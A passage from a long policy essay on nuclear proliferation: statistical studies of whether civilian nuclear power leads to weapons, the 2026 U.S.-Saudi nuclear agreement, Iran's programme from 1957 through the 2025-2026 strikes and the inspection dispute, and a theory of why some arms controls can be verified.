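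The two findings are hard to separate because suppliers often sold both kinds of help together, as West Germany did in its 1975 deal with Brazil. A researcher who counts agreements will also measure some of the effect of the sensitive transfers that came with them.

### Countries with power reactors

Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, asked whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek weapons. His main data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and he checked whether the country started a weapons programme the following year. He left out research reactors. The table shows his raw rates, with the number of programmes each rate implies.

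| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The lower half of the table shows that countries running or building a power reactor started weapons programmes at two and a half times the rate of other countries, which critics of nuclear trade can fairly cite. But the higher rate is based on only four of the fifteen programmes. If reactors made no difference, about two programmes would be expected in this group, and four or more would occur by chance about one time in nine. The data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to an eightfold increase, according to a rough calculation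 that treats every country-year as independent.

Three of those four programmes began while the country was building a reactor but did not yet have one running. Countries in that position started weapons programmes at a rate of about 1.6 per cent a year (three in 188 country-years), eight times the rate in countries that were neither running nor building a reactor. Three cases are weak evidence, and one of them is Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor by the time it started seeking weapons. But they suggest that these governments wanted reactors and bombs at about the same time, rather than being tempted to seek bombs after years of producing electricity.

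Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build whether or not they have nuclear power. To account for this, Miller ran nine regressions, combining three measures of nuclear energy with three sets of controls. In seven of them, nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of seeking weapons, and none of the nine effects was significant at the 5 per cent level. On the measure that includes unfinished reactors, the odds were still 40 per cent higher after controlling for income and industry. Industrial capacity, by comparison, multiplied the odds by about seven.

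The order of events also suggests that nuclear power does not simply lead to weapons. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had a nuclear energy programme before they sought weapons, and of these only Argentina had a reactor running by then. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started work on weapons before they built power reactors. Another 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons.

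Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. The difference is small and depends on how Miller classifies North Korea, where an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor. If he counts North Korea as having an energy programme, the success rate is 50 per cent for countries with such programmes and 29 per cent for those without. The advantage mostly disappears or reverses with two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes.

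Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power because weapons programmes are rare. His results are good evidence that nuclear power does not usually lead to weapons. They do not rule out a moderate effect, such as a 40 per cent increase in the odds, which might well matter to a government deciding whether to sell a reactor.

### Suspicion and dependence

Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that they also make building one politically harder, because they attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and leave their owners dependent on foreign suppliers.

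For the intelligence part of his argument, Miller used sixty declassified American assessments of weapons programmes in fifteen countries. Analysts underestimated the programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 per cent of the others. Miller treats this as evidence of more timely detection. But analysts also overestimated the programme in 48 per cent of the assessments of countries with reactors, compared with 15 per cent of the others. They were right about equally often in both groups, about a third of the time. On these figures, American analysts were more inclined to suspect countries with reactors, but their assessments of those countries were hardly more accurate.

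However, suspicion alone may bring pressure on a country. Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for those without an energy programme.

Sanctions can also hurt more when a country needs foreign fuel. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel.

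In the late 1940s, Sweden planned to produce electricity and get plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But it relied on American heavy water, and by 1963 its engineers had decided that reactors using American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States attached conditions to both. Sweden also had other reasons for giving up the bomb, but the civilian programme that was meant to help it build weapons had made building them harder.

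Sweden and Taiwan were friendly to the United States, and Miller calls them easy cases for his argument. South Africa, India and Pakistan all used energy programmes to justify plants that later made material for bombs. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if the country stopped its weapons work. Dependence on suppliers restrains a government only if the suppliers are willing to cut it off, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities.

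Refusing to sell reactors does not remove the danger either. In 1983 Iraq was already working on enrichment instead of a reactor, but the CIA had identified no weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be able to build a bomb by the 1990s.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they classify the same countries differently. In the coding Miller uses, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons without a power reactor built or under construction, so in his data they are evidence that governments can seek a bomb without nuclear energy. But all five also signed agreements related to nuclear power, so Fuhrmann's data record them as countries that received or could expect civilian help.

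Miller's measure also excludes CIRUS and Osirak, because both were research reactors. If training and research reactors do raise the risk, they raise it in many of his comparison countries, which would make power reactors look less dangerous than they are. His results therefore do not refute Fuhrmann's claim about research reactors and training.

Fuhrmann's results are more exposed to reverse causality. A government that wants the option of a bomb may sign agreements and send students abroad years before it does anything a dataset would record as pursuit. Sweden was planning for that option before it had a reactor. A lag of about a year, such as the one Miller uses, cannot remove this problem. Only a study of what governments intended when they asked for help could do so, but they rarely left a candid record.

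Suppliers did little to keep risky customers out. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann's companion study of the same agreements, found that suppliers gave help for political reasons, such as strengthening relations with other countries, and found very little sign that non-proliferation norms guided them. A country in a dangerous region could therefore attract help from a powerful friend for the same reasons that made it want a bomb. Miller's results may have the opposite bias, because a government content to rely on foreign fuel may never have wanted weapons much. He controls for rivalries and alliances, but such controls can't fully capture a government's intentions.

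The evidence is strongest against exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for weapons and which statistical studies link to their spread. Training scientists and supplying research reactors probably helped some governments that were already interested in weapons, as in India, though nobody has shown how many would have succeeded without that help. The case against selling power reactors that run on imported fuel is weak, as long as suppliers are prepared to stop deliveries.

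The evidence on latency is less reassuring. Of the twenty-one countries that have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, fifteen had nuclear energy programmes. Miller replies that a country that could build a bomb but has not cannot start a nuclear war. That is true, but much of the safety he describes then depends on governments continuing to choose not to build one.

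### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

On 22 July 2026 the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear co-operation agreement under Section 123, which the United States also used for its first reactor exports in the 1950s. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. The Trump administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August and said the deal would revive the American nuclear industry.

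The main dispute over the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement is about enrichment. In 2019 the Saudi energy minister said his country wanted "the full cycle", including enriching its own uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that under the agreement the two governments would first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense, rather than approve a plant outright.

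Opponents say this still opens an unprecedented route to American enrichment technology. They point out that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said Saudi Arabia would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, demanded the "gold-standard" terms of the American agreement with the United Arab Emirates, according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. Under those terms, the buyer formally gives up enrichment and reprocessing.

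Opponents also object to the inspection terms. Saudi Arabia has had a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 2009, but the deal does not require it to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA would apply a special bilateral arrangement, and only at sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that this would not let inspectors follow up evidence of secret work at undeclared sites, which inspectors failed to detect in Iraq before 1991.

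Supporters can cite Miller for part of their case. In the policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller (2017) advised the United States not to insist on the gold standard, because buyers could go to Russia or another supplier that did not require it. He thought the United States would do better to win the contracts and use diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to prevent enrichment later.

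But helping a customer to enrich goes much further than not demanding a formal renunciation. In Miller's account, energy programmes restrain governments because they bring scrutiny and dependence on imported fuel. A Saudi enrichment plant would reduce that dependence, and the bilateral arrangement would leave other Saudi sites under the older, weaker inspection rules. His findings support the sale of reactors much better than they support the enrichment provision. The best argument for that provision is that Washington would know more about a Saudi plant, and have more influence over it, if the United States were involved than if Saudi Arabia built it alone or with another supplier.

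Trump has also made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although this condition is not in the agreement's text. On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the agreement, which was then due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that the resolution's Democratic sponsors plan to return to the issue once their party controls Congress.

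## Iran's nuclear programme, from American export to war, 1957 to 2026

The United States signed a nuclear co-operation agreement with Iran in March 1957, under the export programme that Eisenhower had begun, and later supplied a research reactor for Tehran. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. A revolution had by then turned Iran from an ally into an enemy, but American officials' worries about an Iranian bomb and the argument over what the NPT entitles Iran to build both began while the two countries were still allies.

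### The Shah's reactors

The small, 5-megawatt Tehran reactor started up in 1967. It first ran on about 5 kg of American weapons-grade uranium, a fifth of a significant quantity. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and its safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974.

By then Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi wanted 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power within about twenty years. High oil prices had given him the money, and he argued that Iran should prepare for the day its oil ran out. A West German company began building two reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and a French company contracted to build two more. He hoped to buy another eight from the United States. He also lent about a billion dollars towards Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, in return for a share of its output.

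The American government wanted the reactor orders, with a recession coming, and it wanted to please the Shah, but it was uneasy about the weapons risk. Declassified papers from the National Security Archive show that Pentagon officials pointed out in 1974 that the planned reactors could produce enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. State Department officials feared that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might see the bomb as the final thing Iran needed to dominate the region. That June a journalist asked the Shah whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, and he reportedly answered "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His officials quickly denied it.

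The talks stalled over reprocessing. The United States wanted a veto over what Iran did with spent American fuel, and it proposed a reprocessing plant run by several countries. The Shah said this conflicted with Iran's sovereignty and that the French and Germans would never ask for it. In 1976 the United States offered to buy back the spent fuel. Kissinger expected it to use this option every time, so that Iran would keep a right to reprocess but never get to use it. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation then said that an assured fuel supply mattered most. American officials could not fully promise that because a regulator had to review every shipment.

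Kissinger told *The Washington Post* in 2005 that the deal had been "a commercial transaction" and that he didn't think proliferation had come up, but his own cables show otherwise. The two sides finished negotiating in 1978. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Byrne and Burr, 2015) describes a draft from that May under which Iran would not reprocess or enrich American-supplied uranium unless both governments agreed. The 1979 revolution came before anyone had signed it.

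The new government halted most of the work. The West Germans left Bushehr unfinished, and Iraqi aircraft bombed it during the war of the 1980s. The United States stopped fuelling the Tehran reactor, and Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran, which had invested in it. Iranian officials still cite these episodes as proof that they can't depend on foreign fuel. The episodes are their best evidence, but Russia later completed one reactor at Bushehr and supplies its fuel.

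### Natanz and the earlier weapons work

Iran revived the programme in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 it bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan's network. In August 2002 an exile opposition group announced that the government was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak.

Building Natanz without telling the IAEA was not clearly a breach, because the rule that then applied to Iran required a government to hand over the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors then found breaches. Iran had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium and had separated a small amount of plutonium. In 2003 it accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. It went back to the old rule in 2007, and two years later Western leaders revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain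 at Fordow.

The IAEA also investigated whether Iran had worked on the bomb itself. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, that some activities had continued until 2009, and that none had gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. Its board then closed the investigation. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA has been pursuing this second investigation since 2019.

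Iran maintains that the board settled the matter in 2015. That answer covers the weapons studies the IAEA knew about then, but it does not explain the particles, which raise the narrower question of whether Iran has undeclared nuclear material. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. That judgment does not rule out undeclared material, since a government can hide old material without having decided to use it.

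Iran bases its claim to enrich uranium on Article IV of the NPT, whose text favours it. But the right comes with a duty to accept safeguards, which Iran had breached. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and such orders bind UN members even where the treaty would allow the activity. Iran called the order illegitimate and kept adding centrifuges. In 2010, after talks on buying new fuel for the Tehran reactor failed, it began enriching to 20 per cent. This step had a civilian explanation, because the reactor runs on 20 per cent fuel.

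### What the 2015 agreement limited

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The other governments lifted sanctions and accepted Iran's enrichment programme without conceding that Iran had a right to it, so both sides could claim to have won the argument of the 1970s. The agreement also set numerical limits where the NPT sets none.

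| | Iran in 2013 | Under the 2015 agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched stock | About 7 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride at up to 5%, plus some at 20% | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000, with 9,000 more installed | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Access | Declared nuclear plants | Also centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, and undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol | 20 years for workshops, 25 for mills |

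American officials said that Iran could have produced one bomb's worth of material in two to three months before the agreement, and would need at least a year under it. The separative work formula gives the same answer if each of the old machines does 0.9 units of work a year and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. Producing one significant quantity at 90 per cent from uranium at 3.67 per cent takes about 1,900 units of work and 740 kg of the 3.67 per cent uranium. But 300 kg of the gas contains only 203 kg of uranium, so the operator would have to make up the rest from natural uranium, which raises the total to about 4,400 units.

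| | Ample stock at 3.67% | Stock held to 300 kg of gas |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | 2½ months | 6 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 5 months | 12 months |

Neither the cap on machines nor the cap on the stock would have extended the time to a year on its own. Halving the number of machines doubles the time, and removing the stock roughly doubles it too. The cap on enrichment level protected both limits, because even a small stock enriched to 20 per cent would have restored most of the enrichment work they had removed.

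All of this applies only to plants that inspectors know about, which is why they also watched the workshops and the mills. A government that wanted a secret enrichment plant would have had to hide every stage of its supply of centrifuges and uranium. If Iran refused entry to a suspicious site, a joint commission could decide the matter by vote within 24 days. Critics thought this was enough time to clean up a site. It is enough time to remove papers or a small test rig, but probably not every trace of uranium from a building that had processed it.

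The agreement also blocked the plutonium route to a bomb for a time. Iran removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have made enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and promised not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years.

### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

The better objection was that the agreement's limits would expire. Iran could have begun adding better centrifuges in January 2026, and after 2031 it could have held any amount of enriched uranium, with sanctions lifted years earlier. When President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, his reasons included these expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping within the main limits.

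Trump restored sanctions and expected Iran to accept a stricter deal. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits one at a time, citing clauses that let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the centrifuge workshops. That April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent. The American withdrawal brought about the larger Iranian programme that critics of the deal had feared after 2026, but several years earlier and with fewer inspections.

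In those years Iran also gained practical knowledge that no later agreement could take back. By November 2021 it was learning to switch groups of advanced centrifuges quickly from 5 to 20 per cent enrichment, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2021* (2021) by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. The institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report November 2024* (2024) put the capacity of the centrifuges then enriching uranium at about 31,400 separative work units a year. That is about a fifth of what one large power reactor needs, but in theory it is enough to enrich one significant quantity from 60 to 90 per cent in a day and a half. Iran's whole stock of 60 per cent uranium as of June 2025 would have taken just over two weeks.

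Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of those 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the rest is an estimate based on the plants' operating records. If Iran enriched all 440.9 kg further, it would have enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard.

Western governments say that uranium enriched to 60 per cent has no credible civilian purpose in Iran. The Bushehr reactor uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, and the Tehran reactor uses 20 per cent. Iranian officials have said that the 60 per cent material was for making medical isotopes, and Iran did turn a little of it into targets for that purpose. But the world's producers of the main medical isotope together used only 40 to 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year before they began switching to less enriched uranium, and the IAEA noted in June 2026 that Iran's isotope plant was not processing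 any uranium targets. Iran is right that the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment, but the size of the stock and the date production began point to a bargaining chip or a hedge.

### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over the undeclared material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were to meet again. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

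Israel argued that Iran was close to a bomb and that waiting would make it impossible to stop. It had some grounds for saying that Iran could make the material quickly. But American intelligence had found no sign three months earlier that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the IAEA had not reported any declared uranium missing.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, and Iranian officials have since said the country is no longer enriching. But much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appears to have survived, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the stock is intact, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also reports.

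The IAEA pulled its inspectors out by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. In Cairo that September, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, agreed on a procedure for inspectors to return. Inspectors regained access to many undamaged sites. But European governments had already begun restoring the old UN sanctions, which came back into force later in September, and Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. In November the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran responded by declaring the agreement dead.

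### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspection. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and mainly targeted military commanders, air defences and missiles, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also hit nuclear sites. The IAEA used commercial satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the operating reactor at Bushehr.

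In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the terms required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Diluting the 60 per cent stock to 3.67 per cent would leave enough uranium-235 for the same ten bombs, but each would take about fifteen times as much separative work. That would meaningfully increase warning time, provided inspectors could first confirm that none of the stock was missing.

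They never got the chance, because the fighting resumed within weeks, and Iran accused the United States of breaking the memorandum. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council was unlikely to act because Russia and China had voted against the referral. Both countries also deny that the old sanctions are back in force.

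In early November the United States carried out new strikes on Iran while Trump said talks were progressing, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). Iran meanwhile ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported.

### What the bombing did to knowledge of the programme

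Until June 2025 inspectors regularly checked the 60 per cent stock and could count the centrifuges in the declared plants. A year later the IAEA could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium. The agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is inside the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts were unknown. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance but cannot show what the vehicles are carrying.

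Some of these gaps in knowledge predate the bombing. Nobody from the IAEA has seen the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so before the war the agency could not say how many centrifuges Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

That older gap has become more dangerous because uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further work to reach weapons grade. Producing one significant quantity would take about 126 separative work units, which 500 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could supply in three or four months. Newer models could do it faster or in smaller numbers. Such a plant would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The bombs destroyed the big plants, which Iran would need to fuel reactors or to start again from natural uranium, but did not rule out a small plant that could enrich the existing stock to weapons grade.

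Defenders of the strikes can reply that building a bomb now looks much harder than it did. Iran would have to dig out or move its enriched uranium while watched by American and Israeli intelligence, which had penetrated the programme deeply enough to find its scientists at home. It would then have to convert the uranium from gas to metal, and the attacks damaged the Isfahan site where it could have done so. All this is plausible, and Iran is probably further from a bomb than it was on 12 June 2025. But with no inspectors there, any warning would have to come from spies and satellites, and nobody on the ground could catch what they missed or correct a false alarm like the one they raised over Iraq in 2002.

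Inspectors can no longer account for Iran's declared uranium, whereas they could still account for Iraq's after the Israeli raid on Osirak.

### The dispute over inspections

By November 2026 inspectors could visit only Bushehr, where they had last been in September. At the board meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026) had set out the four governments' case two months earlier. The IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to stay away and was ready to return at short notice. Iran had told the agency nothing about the state of the bombed plants or the uranium, although no government may suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

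In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, responded that safe access was "materially impossible" during a war, and that the IAEA had acknowledged this by withdrawing its staff. He invoked the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a government suspend a duty that events have made impossible to perform. He added that in 25 years of inspections the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "one gram", and that the attackers were now asking the board to punish the country they had attacked.

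This is a reasonable argument for keeping inspectors out of a collapsed hall under threat of further bombing, but it doesn't explain why Iran can't submit the report on the affected plants and material that the safeguards agreement requires. Iranian officials could write that report in Tehran, and the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters there.

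Iran's reason for withholding the letter is different and harder to dismiss. In November Iran told the board's members that it had no guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks", since the United States sits on the board and would learn of it. The United States was also offering up to 20 million dollars for information about the programme. Limits on where inspectors went were enough to protect West Germany's trade secrets, but they would not protect Iran, because inspectors need to know where the uranium is, and anyone planning to bomb it would want the same information.

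The Western governments have not answered this point well. A promise not to attack sites under inspection would answer it directly, but two of the countries that would have to make it are at war with Iran, and Iran's silence about the uranium makes them less willing to do so. Grossi has suggested "technical and gradual measures" as a way back to inspections, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

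Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, hardened the position on 29 November. He ruled out inspections under threat of attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state television channel. On 7 December he said that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said Iran's own experts would rebuild the damaged plants.

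## Satellites, encryption, chemicals and biology: why some controls could be checked

Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help an enemy. Iran's fear that inspectors' findings will guide the next air strike is an extreme case of this problem. Governments have accepted the risk for nuclear plants and chemical factories, but not for satellites or biological laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the difference to the technologies themselves.

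### Two properties and two problems

They score each technology on integration and on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Distinguishability depends on whether the two versions look different, whether they are developed separately and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has guns and armour that no freighter carries, and shipyards build the two by different methods. A tank of bacteria may look the same whether its owner is making a vaccine or a weapon.

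Low distinguishability creates a detection problem. A government can cheat in plain view, so the others need better spies or more intrusive inspections.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, and they create a disclosure problem. An inspector who examines one type of drone may learn the weak points of others built with the same parts, and will also see other equipment nearby. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could show an enemy what to bomb in a war, or a competitor how to build a better battery.

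Vaynman and Volpe applied these scores to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Neither problem is severe: 2 episodes, both with agreements | Disclosure problem: 16 episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries |
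| **Hard to tell apart** | Detection problem: 6 episodes, 3 with agreements | Both problems (the "dead zone"): 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

Most conventional weapons have only the disclosure problem, and governments have dealt with it by doing without inspections or limiting them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections of tanks and aircraft but restricted when and where they could take place.

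The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology (since 1953), space technology (since 1970) and drones (since 2006). Only biotechnology has a treaty, which has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

### Why nuclear technology was manageable

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart on all four counts, because the two routes diverge late. But the technology's integration is low, since armed forces keep nuclear weapons for a narrow set of missions and the civilian industry mostly makes electricity at separate sites.

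That is why West Germany's worry about espionage stayed within the nuclear industry. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials also saw an advantage in being inspected, because the Soviet government would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany had no secret bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe concede that inspection data could help an enemy target nuclear plants, but they consider the risk modest because the rest of a country's forces stay hidden. The risk is greater for Iran, so the danger of disclosure depends on both the technology and what the other side is likely to do with the information.

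### How well the data support the theory

Long-range rockets are the best test of the theory, because the technology changed while the two main governments negotiating stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

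American reconnaissance satellites had also improved, and the Soviet arsenal had caught up with the American one. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate focused on visible differences between the rockets, not better cameras. This is good evidence that the dual-use problem had gone away, but weaker evidence that the two governments would have reached a deal if the Soviet arsenal had still been smaller.

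Across the whole dataset, Vaynman and Volpe count 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. In two of the neutral cases, firearms before 1840 and hypersonic vehicles, governments had other reasons not to want limits. The other three are airships, railcars and torpedoes, which victors restricted after a war, when defeated countries have to accept disclosure. Vaynman and Volpe recount in their appendix that after the First World War, Allied inspectors tried to separate arms machinery from ordinary machinery in some 7,000 German factories. One company made artillery under the guise of railway work, and the inspectors had to keep returning unannounced.

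The figure of 23 overstates the support for the theory. Where only one of the two problems is severe, Vaynman and Volpe predict "modest" prospects, which fits success or failure. They count both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the NPT as strong support for the same hypothesis. The theory clearly predicts either agreement or no agreement in only seven of the 29 episodes. One of those is motor vehicles, where the absence of a treaty is weak evidence because the summary of results lists no attempt at one.

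The coding also leaves room for judgement. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical scores. Both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are little used as weapons by armed forces but widely used in the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals among the manageable cases and biotechnology in the dead zone, based on whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in the negotiations. This comes close to using the outcome to choose the prediction.

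They do not claim that technology determines the outcome, and they deliberately set politics aside by assuming everything else is equal. For example, the two superpowers had their own reasons for wanting the NPT, and the theory mainly explains why other countries could accept its inspections. In general, the theory is better at explaining what kind of checking an agreement contains than whether one will be reached.

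### The anti-satellite talks

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. American officials thought their own intelligence could spot any deployment large enough to matter. They also worried that if they asked to inspect Soviet launches, the Soviet Union would ask to inspect the launches of American spy satellites.

Within a decade it had become harder to tell what a spacecraft was for, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Carter administration opened talks in 1978 on banning anti-satellite weapons, although its officials had already concluded that a ban would be extremely difficult to verify. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle listed as a weapon. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that the shuttle was harmless. According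 to New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space*, the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle at the time.

Vaynman and Volpe say that these disagreements stalled the talks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Papers from the time are more hopeful. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Cyrus Vance thought an initial agreement was possible at the coming summit if the Soviet Union accepted a one-year ban on tests. One Soviet concern he listed was the political question of whose satellites the agreement would protect. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* reported that the two delegations had begun a joint draft that May. The talks adjourned in June without agreement, and The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR -- and US -- work on satellite-killers* (1980) reported that the Soviet Union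 was testing again by the following April. Hafner, writing while the talks were suspended, still thought the prospects were good.

A ban on everything that could disable a satellite was probably impossible to check, but a ban on tests seems to have been achievable. Worsening relations did at least as much as the shuttle to prevent a test ban.

In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration cited both of the problems Vaynman and Volpe describe to explain why it would not resume negotiations. It argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that opening American spacecraft to Soviet inspectors might expose sensitive information. A government statement in the CIA's online archive added that the United States relied on so few satellites that even small-scale cheating would be dangerous.

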